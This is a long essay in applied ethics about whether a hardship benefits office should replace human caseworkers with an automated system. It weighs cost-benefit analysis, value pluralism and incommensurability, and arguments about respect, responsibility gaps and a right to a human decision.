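Sunstein (2021), in *Some Costs & Benefits of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, accepts that willingness to pay can be a poor measure of welfare because it depends on wealth. A very rich person might pay $2,000 for something that does her little good, while a very poor person might pay no more than $20 for something that would do her a great deal of good. This is a serious problem for the hardship office, where all the claimants are short of money. If a claimant would pay only $20 for a hearing, that may reflect how little money she has more than how much the hearing would help her.

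Posner and Sunstein reply that poor people often have better uses for their money. If a regulation makes a poor family pay for more safety than it wants, the family may have less to spend on school supplies. This is a good argument when the family pays, for example through the price of a car. But taxpayers pay for the hearings, so the argument gives the office no reason to value a claimant's hearing at $20.

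The office could instead use one value for everybody, as American agencies do when they value a statistical life. It could also ask claimants whether they would rather have a hearing or the $400 it costs. Many would probably take the money. But a family about to lose its home might accept $400 in place of almost anything, so such choices wouldn't prove that hearings are unimportant.

Sunstein's more general defence is that money is only a stand-in for welfare, and that better measures may eventually replace it. For now, he thinks surveys of happiness are too crude to show how a particular regulation affects people's lives. They can also miss things people care about for reasons other than happiness, whereas willingness to pay should in principle reflect every reason a person has for wanting something, including self-respect.

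### Dignity on both sides

*Virtue Analysis* (Marisam, 2014) notes that Sunstein's examples count dignity and similar values only as benefits of regulation, though regulation can harm them too. Adding wheelchair access to a beautiful wilderness lets more people enjoy it but spoils some of its beauty. If officials compare two vague values like these, they can easily adjust the result to suit themselves. If they assume that the two cancel out, they again ignore both. Marisam doesn't choose between these approaches but thinks that agencies need a standard procedure.

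A hearing can also support or harm a claimant's dignity. She may feel that somebody has finally taken her seriously, or she may have to describe her marriage to a stranger who doesn't believe her. The office can still use the $12,500 figure if it treats it as a net loss, after subtracting whatever claimants gain by avoiding such an interview. But a net loss is harder to estimate, and some claimants might not lose anything overall.

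### When the bound is a guess

Farber doubts that officials can set reliable bounds. They turn to breakeven analysis because they know too little to estimate a value, so they may not know the highest or lowest plausible value either. He is especially concerned about unlikely disasters, which officials may dismiss because they all think alike or have never seen one happen.

The hardship office could easily make this mistake. Suppose wrongful refusals led to six deaths a year among the 4,000 unusual claimants. At $9 million a life, the loss would be $54 million, more than the entire gain, even if the other 3,994 lost nothing. An official who pictured a typical claimant would probably set the upper bound far too low.

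Comparison cases can mislead too. The $9 million figure for saving a life comes from the extra wages that workers require for taking small risks, whereas the case for wheelchair access may rest on how much a whole society values fairness. The value of giving someone access could therefore exceed $9 million, even though it sounds obvious that access can't be worth more than a life. Farber likens weighing the two against each other to "comparing the weight of an apple with the color of an orange". He also asks why an official's hunch about these values should count for more than a bus driver's.

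Sunstein concedes that breakeven analysis gives officials little help when they have neither bounds nor good comparisons. He still wants them to publish their assumptions so that others can challenge them and later evidence can correct them. Marisam adds that if officials have to say how much dignity is at stake, they will find it harder to use dignity as an excuse for what they already wanted to do. These are good reasons for the hardship office to publish its $12,500 figure, but if the bounds are as unreliable as Farber fears, the office shouldn't decide on that figure alone.

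### Whether a price misunderstands the good

Some critics would object to pricing a hearing even if everyone had the same income and the office knew all the facts. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that different goods call for different ways of valuing them. We use tools, but we respect people and love our friends, and someone who values a friend only as a tool has misunderstood friendship. Anderson's view suggests that asking what a claimant would pay for a hearing treats it as a product for her private use, when it is a way for officials to show her respect. On this view, citizens should decide what officials owe her by debating it, not by adding up what each of them would pay.

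The economist Frank Ackerman and the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling made a related case in *Priceless* (2004), arguing that money cannot meaningfully express the value of life, health or nature, and that officials should weigh a policy's advantages and disadvantages as a whole without converting them all into dollars. Their view doesn't require the options to be incommensurable, since someone might be sure that keeping the hearings is better and still think that prices are the wrong way to show it.

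Sunstein replies that people constantly make trade-offs in money without valuing everything in the same way. Parents limit what they spend on their children's safety, but they don't love their children the way they love a new kitchen. A price is meant to help officials choose sensibly, not to describe everything a good means to people. Posner and Sunstein also complain that critics haven't explained how officials should decide when a rule is strict enough. For example, American regulators accepted a cost of about $5 billion for making companies disclose their use of minerals that finance atrocities. Officials would need some way to decide whether to accept $50 billion for slightly better disclosure.

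That is a hard question for the critics, but Sunstein makes concessions too. He thinks that if a man planning a last holiday with his dying wife explicitly calculated what it was worth, the calculation would be at odds with his love for her. He also allows that some rights, such as the right not to be tortured, may rule out trade-offs altogether. But he thinks regulators usually can't avoid trade-offs, and the hardship office certainly has to set a budget for its hearings.

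Every decision implies a price, but that price doesn't necessarily show what the decision-makers think something is worth. If the office keeps its caseworkers and gives up $50 million, it gives up $12,500 for each unusual claim, but its officials may not think a hearing is worth $12,500. A court that spends $100,000 on a murder trial doesn't think justice is worth $100,000 either. Welfarists can agree and still want the officials to know what they are giving up. Anderson's supporters may worry that a price would change how officials think about hearings, much as the day-care fine seems to have changed how parents thought about being late. The office could reduce that risk by publishing what its hearings cost without claiming to know what they are worth.

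## The value-pluralist case against a single scale

Publishing the cost of hearings would still leave the hardship office to judge whether claimants lose more or less than $12,500 for each unusual claim. Utilitarians and cost-benefit analysts assume that the loss is above that figure, below it or equal to it, even if nobody can find out which. Some value pluralists think it might be none of these. They think an official could know every relevant fact about the system and the caseworkers and still be right to say that neither is better and that they aren't equally good.

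### Conflicting goods

Pluralism owes much of its modern influence to *Two Concepts of Liberty*, a 1958 lecture by the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin. Berlin argued that people have many goals, which compete with one another and can't all be satisfied even in principle. He thought that anyone who grades all values on one scale treats a moral decision as something "a slide rule could, in principle, perform". In a short statement written in 1994 and published after his death, Berlin (2014) gave the example that justice is not fully compatible with mercy, which fits the hardship office's dilemma over missed deadlines. He had no formula for such conflicts and recommended compromise.

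Conflict between values does not by itself rule out a single scale. The political theorist George Crowder points out that a monist, who in the strict sense thinks that all values reduce to one, can accept that values conflict and still think that one correct formula resolves every conflict. Pluralists therefore need a stronger claim. In *Pluralism and Liberalism*, Berlin and Williams (1994) describe conflicts in which promoting one value means giving up some of another, and there is also no common measure or ranking.

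The philosopher Bernard Williams, who wrote that reply with Berlin, was especially interested in what remains after someone has chosen rightly. *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (Beirlaen, 2011) discusses one of his examples, Agamemnon, the Greek commander whose fleet can't sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter. He has a duty as a commander to further the expedition and a duty as a father not to kill her. Williams thought the overridden duty doesn't disappear, so Agamemnon could reasonably regret what he did even if he believed he had acted for the best.

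This seems contradictory. If Agamemnon ought to do each of two things, then presumably he ought to do both, but nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Williams avoided the contradiction by denying that two duties always imply a duty to do both. Beirlaen thinks this goes too far. Suppose Smith ought either to join the army or to do civilian service, and also, as a pacifist, ought not to join the army. He obviously ought to do civilian service, but that conclusion follows only if we combine his duties. Beirlaen would therefore let duties combine whenever it is possible to fulfil both. The hardship office could then have a duty to give every claimant a fast decision and a duty to give her a hearing, but no duty to do both when it can't.

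If Williams is right, the office may be justified in installing the system and still owe something to the people who lose their hearings, such as an honest explanation and an easy appeal. A calculation of net gain alone would leave out this obligation. But regret is weak evidence for pluralism. Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that was overridden. Monists can explain regret too. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, reports the argument that even a single value such as pleasure has different aspects, so someone who spends a lazy afternoon on the beach might still miss the thrill of hearing good news. A utilitarian can also regret that the woman with the violent husband had to suffer for other people's benefit.

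Another way to avoid the conflict is to define the values so that they fit together. *The Dworkin–Williams debate* (Queloz, 2023) describes how the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin tried this with liberty and equality. Dworkin defined liberty as only the freedom that a government would be wrong to restrict, so a justified restriction takes away no liberty. The hardship office could likewise define mercy as whatever leniency its rules allow, so no refusal under the rules would be unmerciful. Williams replied that redefining a word doesn't stop people from caring about what they cared about before. He also thought the winners of a political dispute should be able to recognize what the losers have given up, partly because the winners need the losers' consent. A claimant may accept a refusal more readily from an office that admits she has lost something.

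### No common unit, or no ranking

Philosophers don't all use "incommensurable" in the same way. Chang applies it to values that have no common unit of measurement, and calls options "incomparable" if they can't be ranked in any way. The difference matters because people can often rank things without a unit. Nobody has a unit that measures both dignity and money, but a system that humiliated every claimant to save the office ten dollars a year would plainly be worse than using caseworkers.

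Ranking values is less useful than it looks. Human life is surely more important than good food, but Chang imagines an emergency doctor who could save lives for twenty hours a day and works sixteen so that she has time for decent meals. She hasn't misunderstood the value of life. Similarly, an official who is sure that mercy matters more than money still doesn't know how many hearings to pay for.

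Two options are incommensurable, in the sense used here, if neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. Joseph Raz's example is the choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz explained how to recognize such options: there is, or could be, a third option that is better than one of them but not better than the other.

### One more dollar a claim

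Suppose an official at the hardship office has studied the trial hearings, the error rates and the savings, and concludes that neither the automated system (A) nor the caseworkers (C) would be better. The supplier then offers an improved system (A+), which makes exactly the same decisions but saves one more dollar a claim, or $100,000 a year. The small-improvement test runs as follows:

1. A+ is better than A, because it does the same work for less.
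2. If A and C were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than C.
3. So if A and C were equally good, A+ would be better than C.
4. But one more dollar a claim doesn't settle the matter, and A+ is not better than C.
5. Therefore A and C are not equally good.

The official already thought that neither was better, so she has now rejected all three possible answers. Wang (2025) explains in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that this violates completeness, a standard assumption of decision theory that for any two options, either one is better or they are equal.

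Without completeness, no single utility function can represent her view. A utility function, *u*, gives each option a number, with higher numbers for better options and the same number for equally good ones. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so *u* must rate the system (A) as better than the caseworkers (C), worse, or equally good. The official denies all three, so no number she could give A would fit her view. For the same reason, a machine that simply maximizes one number can't recognize incommensurable options.

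However, a set of utility functions can represent her view, with one option counting as better than another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. The economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a general result of this kind in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004).

For example, suppose the official thinks it would be reasonable to value the average loss on an unusual claim at anything from $5,000 to $20,000. With 4,000 such claims, the total loss is between $20 million and $80 million a year. Each value in that range gives one utility function, and it is enough to check the two ends:

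| Version of the system | Yearly gain | Net result at $5,000 a claim | Net result at $20,000 a claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 million | +$30 million | −$30 million | Neither is better |
| A+ | $50.1 million | +$30.1 million | −$29.9 million | Neither is better |
| A, with a tenth of the savings | $14 million | −$6 million | −$66 million | Keep the caseworkers |
| A much cheaper system | $90 million | +$70 million | +$10 million | Install it |

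Every function correctly ranks A+ above A, but the functions differ on whether either ranks above the caseworkers. For every function to rank the system above the caseworkers, the supplier would have to save the office more than another $300 a claim. On the pluralist view, no figure between $5,000 and $20,000 is more correct than the others, so the range isn't a margin of error around a true value.

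### Parity

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that the official may have succeeded in comparing the two options. She calls options like these "on a par" and treats parity as a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. By the definition used here, such options are still incommensurable.

Chang's argument for parity works by small steps. Sahlgren and Laitinen illustrate it with job candidates in *Computing Apples and Oranges?*, but it can be adapted to the hardship office. An automated system that gets half of all claims wrong is clearly worse than the caseworkers, so the two are comparable. Suppose its accuracy then improves by a tenth of a percentage point at a time until it becomes A. Chang thinks such a small change, in one respect only, can't make comparable options incomparable. So A must still be comparable with the caseworkers. Since it isn't better, worse or equal,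 they must compare in some other way.

Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that the argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable with". The argument resembles the puzzle in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap being a heap, even though removing every grain leaves nothing. If small steps are unreliable there, they may be unreliable here too. This makes the argument for parity weaker than the small-improvement test, which doesn't depend on a long chain of steps.

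Parity would change how the office defends its decision. According to Chang, many philosophers believe that nobody can rationally justify choosing one incomparable option over another. If the options are on a par, the official can say that she compared them and found both reasonable. But she couldn't represent parity by giving each option a single range of values. The range for A would be −$30 million to +$30 million, and the range for A+ would be −$29.9 million to +$30.1 million. These overlap almost completely, so they don't show that A+ is better than A. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that such ranges are incompatible with parity.

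### Is the ranking merely unknown?

The legal theorist Donald Regan held that any two options can be ranked or are exactly equal, and that people sometimes can't tell which. If he is right, the small-improvement test may reveal only ignorance. Someone who can't tell which of two jars of coins is worth more may still be unable to tell after a penny is added to one of them, but that doesn't prove that the jars are incommensurable.

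Wang responds with Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. The choice would have been hard even if he had known exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how miserable his leaving would make her, so ignorance of the facts isn't the whole difficulty. But the student might still not have known how much each thing mattered, and Wang acknowledges that a minority of philosophers explain hard choices as a kind of ignorance.

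A better response is that ignorance shouldn't make people indifferent to the penny. If you expect the two jars to be worth the same on average, you should take the one with the extra penny. Similarly, if the official thinks the true loss on an unusual claim is equally likely to be anywhere between $5,000 and $20,000, she should expect it to be $12,500. That makes A and C equal in expected value, so the extra dollar a claim should decide the matter. If that seems absurd to her, ordinary ignorance doesn't explain her difficulty. Regan's supporters could say that the official has no precise probabilities, but then they have admitted a different kind of incompleteness.

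Regan may still be right that there is a hidden ranking, but it would be of little use to the office, which can't tell a claimant that she was denied a hearing because of a ranking nobody knows.

### Is it vagueness?

The philosopher John Broome suggested that "better than" is vague in these cases, as "bald" is. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, and for some men it is neither true nor false that they are bald. It might likewise be neither true nor false that the system is better than the caseworkers. Espinoza (2008) argues in *The small improvement argument* that the test can't distinguish this kind of vagueness from real incomparability.

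Broome also argued that vagueness is the right explanation. Suppose many versions of the system are ordered by yearly gain, from zero to $100 million. Pluralists think there is a middle zone where it is definitely false that the system is better and definitely false that the caseworkers are. The edges of this zone surely aren't sharp, so near the upper edge there should be versions for which it is false that the caseworkers are better but unclear whether the system is. Broome thought this was impossible. If it is false that the caseworkers are better, and not false that the system is, then the comparison favours the system, and that is enough to make the system better. So the zone must either have sharp edges, which is hard to believe, or be vague throughout.

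Critics have offered counterexamples to Broome's principle, and philosophers still disagree about it. Even if he is right, his view does little to support the claim that the office must automate because of the numbers. When something is vague, people can draw a line, as legislators do when they set the age of adulthood at eighteen. The office could likewise decide to value the loss at $10,000 a claim, which would favor the automated system. But it would have chosen that figure, as legislators chose eighteen, without discovering what a hearing is worth.

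### Can incomplete preferences be exploited?

A more practical objection is that someone without a complete ranking can be led into a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Chang calls these "value pumps". Suppose one minister installs A+. The next minister considers A+ no better than the caseworkers and brings them back. A third considers the caseworkers no better than A and replaces them with A. No minister chose anything worse than what was already in place, but the office now pays $100,000 a year more than it did under the first minister for the same decisions.

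This couldn't happen if the options were equally good. If A+ were as good as C, and C were as good as A, then A+ would be as good as A, and the last minister would have lost nothing. So the danger does come from incommensurability.

The office can protect itself by refusing to adopt anything worse than an option it has previously given up. The third minister would then have to keep the caseworkers or return to A+. This rule works without requiring anyone to rank A against C, though monists may find it strange that the choice between them depends on something that happened years ago and doesn't affect how good either of them is. Ministers also don't have to make a change merely because it would be no worse, and the expense of retraining staff and replacing software is a good reason not to. The objection shows that the office should keep good records and avoid pointless changes, but not that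 there is a complete ranking.

### Do choices reveal the weights?

People do make choices like these, and an economist might say that they thereby reveal how much weight they give to each value.

But the theory of revealed preference assumes completeness, as Wang points out, so it can't use a single choice as evidence for completeness. An official who keeps the caseworkers may prefer them, may consider the options equal, or may have had to choose before a deadline. We could learn more from a series of choices. If she always switched to the system when the gain passed $63 million, she would be acting as though she had a precise ranking, but if she might go either way at any figure between $20 million and $80 million, we would have no reason to think she had one.

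A statistician could still calculate average weights from her decisions, and the office could build them into its software. Those weights would describe what she tended to do, but they wouldn't show that she would have been wrong to decide differently.

None of the four replies refutes the pluralists, although the first two offer serious alternative explanations of the small-improvement test. Every choice may still have a correct answer, but the office can't assume so without argument.

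### What the office may conclude

If the system and the caseworkers really are incommensurable, the gain does not have to win. The utilitarian argument needed the change to add more well-being than the lost hearings would take away, and there would be no fact that it does. But the gain does not have to lose either, because saying "you can't put a price on mercy" gives the office no more reason to keep its caseworkers than to replace them.

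Pluralists sometimes overlook this. *Value pluralism does not support liberalism* criticizes the political theorist William Galston for arguing that incommensurable values justify a presumption in favour of letting people live as they choose. If neither of two ways of life is better, that alone is not a reason to let the individual choose. By the same reasoning, incommensurability can't support a presumption in favour of keeping caseworkers. There may be other grounds for that presumption, such as the office never being able to rehire them, but those need their own defence.

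Many choices remain clear. A musician with a badly paid job may struggle to decide whether to become an accountant, but Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, notes that the choice would be easy if the accounting job took only ten hours a week. In the hardship office, every function in the set ranks the caseworkers higher if only a tenth of the savings arrive. Even someone who doesn't believe in a single scale can use a breakeven figure to help find where the clear cases end.

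The office may also have a third option, which is to let the system approve claims and send the 30,000 proposed refusals to a hearing, at a cost of $12 million. If the hearings prevented the whole loss on the unusual claims, the office would be $38 million better off than with the caseworkers. With the fully automated system, it would be at most $30 million better off at any value in the official's range. The mixed system would therefore be better than both A and C, and would remain so as long as the hearings prevented more than 60% of the loss.

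If no option is better than the others, the officials still have to decide. Williams worried in *Conflicts of values* (1981) that pluralists might too often be rueful spectators of changes made by other people. The officials could toss a coin. The philosopher Thomas Nagel explains in *The Fragmentation of Value* that an arbitrary choice is fine if two options are evenly balanced, but troubling if there seem to be decisive reasons for each, because it means acting against some of those reasons without being able to say that they were outweighed.

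Kozlovski, following Chang, thinks that people can settle such choices by making a commitment, for instance to being someone who puts music before money. This is attractive when the person choosing will live with the result, but the officials won't, since claimants bear the loss and taxpayers provide the money. If the office commits to being an institution that hears people, or one that pays them quickly, it should do so publicly so that claimants and voters can object.

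Some laws already allow for choices without an exact ranking. Sahlgren and Laitinen describe Finnish guidance that lets an employer choose someone from an underrepresented group among applicants with "roughly the same qualifications". The employer doesn't have to show that the applicants are exactly equal, and one extra publication on a rival's CV doesn't have to decide who gets the job.

### When disagreement isn't error

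Incommensurability also affects the argument about noise. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein treat a bail decision essentially as a prediction of whether the defendant will flee or reoffend. Tasioulas objects that a judge may also have to consider how serious the charge is and what will happen to the defendant's dependants. There may be no single best way to reconcile these considerations. If so, two judges can decide the same case differently without either being mistaken, and some of what looks like noise is acceptable variation.

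A claimant might file three days late because her son was ill. One caseworker might accept the claim out of mercy, while another might reject it out of fairness to those who filed on time. A noise audit would record a disagreement, but both decisions may be acceptable.

Tasioulas's argument doesn't justify every disagreement between caseworkers. If one caseworker pays the woman whose husband controls her savings and another refuses her, the second has made a mistake. The argument also doesn't cover a caseworker who is lenient in the morning and strict when she is hungry, since her hunger has nothing to do with mercy or fairness. The office could try to distinguish such errors from acceptable disagreement by asking each caseworker, as part of its audit, whether the opposite decision on a claim she had just decided would have been wrong or merely different. If most thought both answers were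 defensible, the office would have some evidence that the variation was acceptable, though the caseworkers might share a blind spot.

The main reply is that the office should treat like cases alike, which Tasioulas calls "horizontal equity". Suppose two women file three days late for the same reason, and only one gets paid. The other can fairly complain, even if each decision would have been acceptable on its own, because any reason the office could give for refusing her would apply equally to the woman it paid. And if both answers are acceptable, the office could choose one and apply it to everybody without making any decision worse. Incommensurability explains why the caseworkers disagree, but it doesn't justify letting the disagreement continue.

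A pluralist may answer that real cases are seldom so alike. A uniform rule might treat a claim that was late because a child was sick the same as one that was late because of a forgotten letter, while a caseworker would notice the difference. That is a good reason to make the rule more flexible, but it doesn't justify treating two identical cases differently. Tasioulas leaves open how to balance consistency and human choice, and thinks there is no guarantee that one solution will prove better overall.

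In an office that pays out public money, horizontal equity seems the stronger consideration when cases really are alike. The caseworkers could respect it by treating their first decision on a sick child as a precedent, without pretending it was the only acceptable answer. They wouldn't need an automated system to follow that precedent.

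## The case that it matters who decides and how

Suppose the hardship office's supplier builds a system that pays everyone who deserves a payment, including the woman with the violent husband, and refuses everyone else. People who think it matters in itself who decides will still see a loss, because the office would turn claimants away without a person having considered their cases.

Tasioulas's contrast between cancer diagnosis and criminal sentencing helps explain this view. A tumour is there or not regardless of who looks for it, whereas a court that sentences a man does something to him on behalf of his fellow citizens. Tasioulas thinks the case for a human judge holds even if every sentencing question has a single correct answer, so his argument doesn't depend on whether pluralists are right about incommensurability.

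The contrast doesn't neatly separate hospitals from courts, though. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) argues that a person should make and communicate the decision when an insurer refuses to pay for a life-saving treatment, just as when a court imposes a life sentence. She objects less to software making a prediction than to letting the prediction settle what happens to a patient. A hardship claim involves both finding facts, such as the balance in a claimant's bank account, and deciding how to treat her, such as whether to excuse her for filing late.

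Defenders of human decisions make at least four claims, about respect, reciprocity, answerability and being heard. An office can provide one of these without another. An official who signs a stack of refusals without reading them can answer for them, but he doesn't understand what they mean for the people refused. A kind receptionist may listen to a claimant for an hour but have no power to help her.

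### Respect from someone who understands

Susienka's argument starts from recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect we owe people simply because they are people, whatever they have achieved. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone making a decision that could change a person's life owes that person recognition respect.
2. Showing it requires someone who understands what the decision means for this particular person, endorses it and takes responsibility for it. Susienka calls this "bearing the moral weight".
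3. AI can't do this, because it has no self-consciousness and doesn't share the human vulnerability that makes compassion possible.
4. So if AI settles the matter, the person doesn't get the respect that others owe her, even if the decision is correct.

On this view, it isn't enough for a human to deliver the decision. In *The Emotional Risk Posed by AI (Artificial Intelligence) in the Workplace*, Danielsen (2023) discusses a large German bank whose staff used to advise customers and decide on their loans. The bank then installed a system that made the final decisions, and the staff still met customers but could only pass on the answer. Fewer borrowers defaulted, but the staff lost their skills and could no longer take responsibility for their customers.

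Susienka also thinks handing over decisions harms the people who used to make them. Officials who have to apply a harsh rule in person keep having to ask whether it is a good one. A caseworker who had refused a dozen women with controlling husbands might start asking her managers to change the rule, while the software would keep applying it. Welfarists can accept this argument too, since better rules would make claimants better off.

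She also argues, less convincingly, that people deserve a judgment about their own case, not a report about people who resemble them, and that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. But it is useful for a patient to know that nine in ten people like her survive an operation. Human caseworkers also generalize, for instance when they doubt a story because they have heard it before from people who were lying.

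### Reciprocity between citizens

Tasioulas says little about what reciprocity between fellow citizens involves. One plausible reading is that a judge lives under the same law as the defendant and could one day be tried under it herself, which is not true of a machine. Reciprocity in this sense differs from respect, because an official who might need a hardship payment next year has a reciprocal relationship with claimants even if she doesn't much care about them. Even if a machine became compassionate, it would still not be a fellow citizen.

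Reciprocity seems most important when the state punishes people, and least important when a bank lends them money. The hardship office lies in between, because it distributes public money under rules that citizens have made for one another. It could perhaps satisfy reciprocity without caseworkers. Voters would be treating each other as equals if they chose the system through their representatives and any of them who fell on hard times had to use it. Tasioulas values democratic participation partly because it affirms that citizens are free and equal. So reciprocity clearly requires citizens to make the rules, but less clearly requires them to apply the rules to every claim.

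### Someone who answers for the decision

A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm for which nobody is properly responsible, although somebody would have been if a person had done the same thing. The philosopher Andreas Matthias pointed out that we normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for its faults. But if the machine learns from experience, it may do things that neither of them could have foreseen.

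Responsibility can be missing in several ways. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, describes a classification from a European Commission report on self-driving cars. After an accident, there may be nobody to give a public account of it, nobody to blame or nobody to pay compensation. Before an accident, there may be nobody with a duty to prevent harm or nobody disposed to take responsibility.

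The hardship office could close most of these gaps. The government could pay compensation without finding anyone at fault, and could appoint a director with a duty to prevent errors and explain them in public. Blame is harder to assign, because a director who tested the system carefully may not deserve any. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that the debate depends partly on an older question about how much reactive attitudes matter. These are attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, which we feel towards people because of how they treat us. A compensation fund is enough if a wronged claimant only wants her money, but it can't give her a sincere apology.

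For answerability to matter even in a system that makes no mistakes, it has to include explaining correct decisions. Tasioulas doubts that a sentencing algorithm could properly explain its decisions, even if experts could inspect how it worked, because the defendant might not be able to recognize its workings as reasons for sending him to prison.

An official's signature may not provide much accountability either. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. Software would read the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend a ruling, which a human referee would review and sign. A referee who disagreed would revise the ruling, and the agency would investigate the discrepancy. Five minutes is hardly enough to read a transcript, and only disagreement would lead to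 an investigation, so a busy referee would have good reasons to sign. The article quotes a warning by the legal scholar Karen Yeung that such people can become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for a system they only partly control.

### The chance to be heard

A claimant who speaks at a hearing may supply facts that are missing from her file. Many people also think she should have a say in what happens to her, whether or not it improves the decision. Tasioulas treats participation as part of well-being. He doesn't think people would be living well if the government put a happiness drug in the water supply, because they would feel good without having done anything. If he is right, even someone who judges decisions only by their effect on well-being could count a hearing as good for the claimant, apart from how it makes her feel.

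The perfect system creates a problem for this claim. If the system is always right, letting a hearing change its decisions can only make them worse, but a hearing with no power to change them is a pretence. The best reply is that the system is right only in the sense that it applies the office's rules correctly. A claimant could still argue that a rule is unjust, or that nobody who wrote it had imagined a case like hers.

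People can sometimes be heard after an automated system has made the first decision. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process, the American legal principle that the government must follow fair procedures in dealing with people. The hardship office could let the system make a provisional decision and then listen to anyone who disputed it, as long as the listener had the power and time to change the result.

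### Caseworkers can be disrespectful too

An obvious reply to all four claims is that real bureaucracies often fail to meet them. A caseworker who glances at a file and ticks "refuse" hasn't borne any moral weight. Her letter may give no intelligible reason, and the claimant may never learn her name. If this is normal at the hardship office, claimants would lose much less through automation than Susienka fears.

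Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticize the argument that machines must be an improvement because people decide so badly. They think it overlooks the special emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people. Their criticism seems logically right, since a caseworker's bad decisions don't make the software good. But defenders of human decisions should compare the software with the office's current caseworkers, or show that the office would pay for better ones.

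Some stories used to criticize automated decisions also prove less than they seem to. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells one from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused help with housing because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. One conscientious person looked into it and found the error. The story is a good argument for letting people correct machines, but it doesn't show that Taylor would have had a complaint if the check had been accurate. A less conscientious official also might not have helped her.

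Delay and error can be disrespectful too. Officials who could pay a desperate family tomorrow, but knowingly make it wait twelve weeks so that a person can decide, aren't taking the family's situation seriously. Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be better than a late decision, and that people who have suffered from biased officials may prefer a machine. She wouldn't stop them from having a machine decide.

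These replies are much stronger for approvals than for refusals. Few claimants would object if no human took moral responsibility for approving their claims. A refused claimant has more reason to want an explanation, a chance to argue and somebody who understands what the refusal will do to her. This supports the mixed system, as long as its hearings before refusals don't become brief formalities.

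### Relief from tragic choices

Danaher thinks it can be good to let a machine make a tragic choice like Agamemnon's, in which a person does something regrettable whatever she chooses. His example is a doctor with two patients, aged 80 and 50, who has the time and resources to save only one. She can persuade herself that the choice isn't tragic, hand it to someone else, or make it and live with the consequences. Each option has drawbacks. If she hands the choice to a colleague, he has to live with it instead, whereas a machine wouldn't suffer from having made it. Danaher claims only that this relief is sometimes worth having, and he acknowledges that some machines make tragic choices more burdensome.

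He treats the burden as a drawback that we might reduce, while Susienka thinks that bearing it is part of how we respect the person affected, and that we should worry about anyone who feels nothing about such a decision. Both have a point. A caseworker troubled by a refusal may read the file again and find a mistake, which helps the claimant. But if she is still losing sleep a month later, it is hard to see how that helps anyone, and she may resign.

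Delegating to a machine doesn't remove the choice either. Somebody has to decide how the hardship system will treat late claims, and that person makes one tragic choice in advance for thousands of people she will never meet. Deciding in advance may well be easier on her than refusing them one at a time, but perhaps only because she doesn't see what happens to them.

### Responsibility that nobody has to bear

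Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023), in *The Value of Responsibility Gaps in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, go further than Danaher, because their argument doesn't require the choice to be tragic or the decision-maker to feel bad. Their main example is very close to the hardship office. A government must choose whether people or an AI system will decide on applications for aid from people of modest means. Both would make equally many mistakes, and of the same kinds. They argue that:

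1. Being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer, partly because of guilt and blame, and partly in itself.
2. If people decide, some of them will be responsible for wrongly refusing applicants.
3. If the AI system decides, just as many applicants will suffer, but nobody will be responsible for wronging them.
4. So there is at least one reason to prefer the AI system.

To support the first premise, they imagine a parent whose daughter Anna is in hospital after a fight with Dora. One of the two started the fight, and the other acted in self-defence. Even if nobody will ever find out who started it, the parent should hope that Anna didn't. This suggests that doing wrong makes a person's life go worse, apart from any punishment.

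One objection is that automation also prevents people from being responsible for good decisions. Munch and colleagues reply that wrongdoing can matter more. Suppose a recruiter gets 10 points for each correct decision and loses 10 for each wrong one. A recruiter who handles two applications correctly scores 20, and so does one who handles three correctly and rejects a fourth applicant because of racial prejudice. Most of us would much rather be the first recruiter.

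But that example depends on the prejudice. Most mistakes at the hardship office are presumably more like misreading a bank statement. A caseworker who does this after an honest effort has done little wrong, so automation would spare her little wrongdoing. If a caseworker is prejudiced, the office should remove her for the claimants' sake, whether or not this also spares her from doing wrong. Munch and colleagues claim only that responsibility gaps have some value, which is consistent with avoiding them in most real cases. They make a good case for that claim, but they don't show that sparing officials from wrongdoing should outweigh a claimant's interest in having someone answer to her.

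### Is there a right to a human decision?

Some legal systems already give people limited rights to human involvement. Huq considers four possible justifications for a general right of this kind: human decisions may be more accurate overall, individuals may need them to take part and receive reasons, machine decisions may be insufficiently reasoned or tailored to the individual, and machine decisions may harm other people. He concludes that none of these is sufficient. He also argues that people are involved in machine decisions anyway, since they design the systems, so the disagreement is about when they should be involved.

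Huq would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could enforce to protect people from unfairness, discrimination and invasions of privacy. In statistics, predictions are well calibrated if events given an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time. He thinks machine decisions are most feasible where there are many similar cases and enough past data to predict outcomes well, and he includes welfare decisions in this category.

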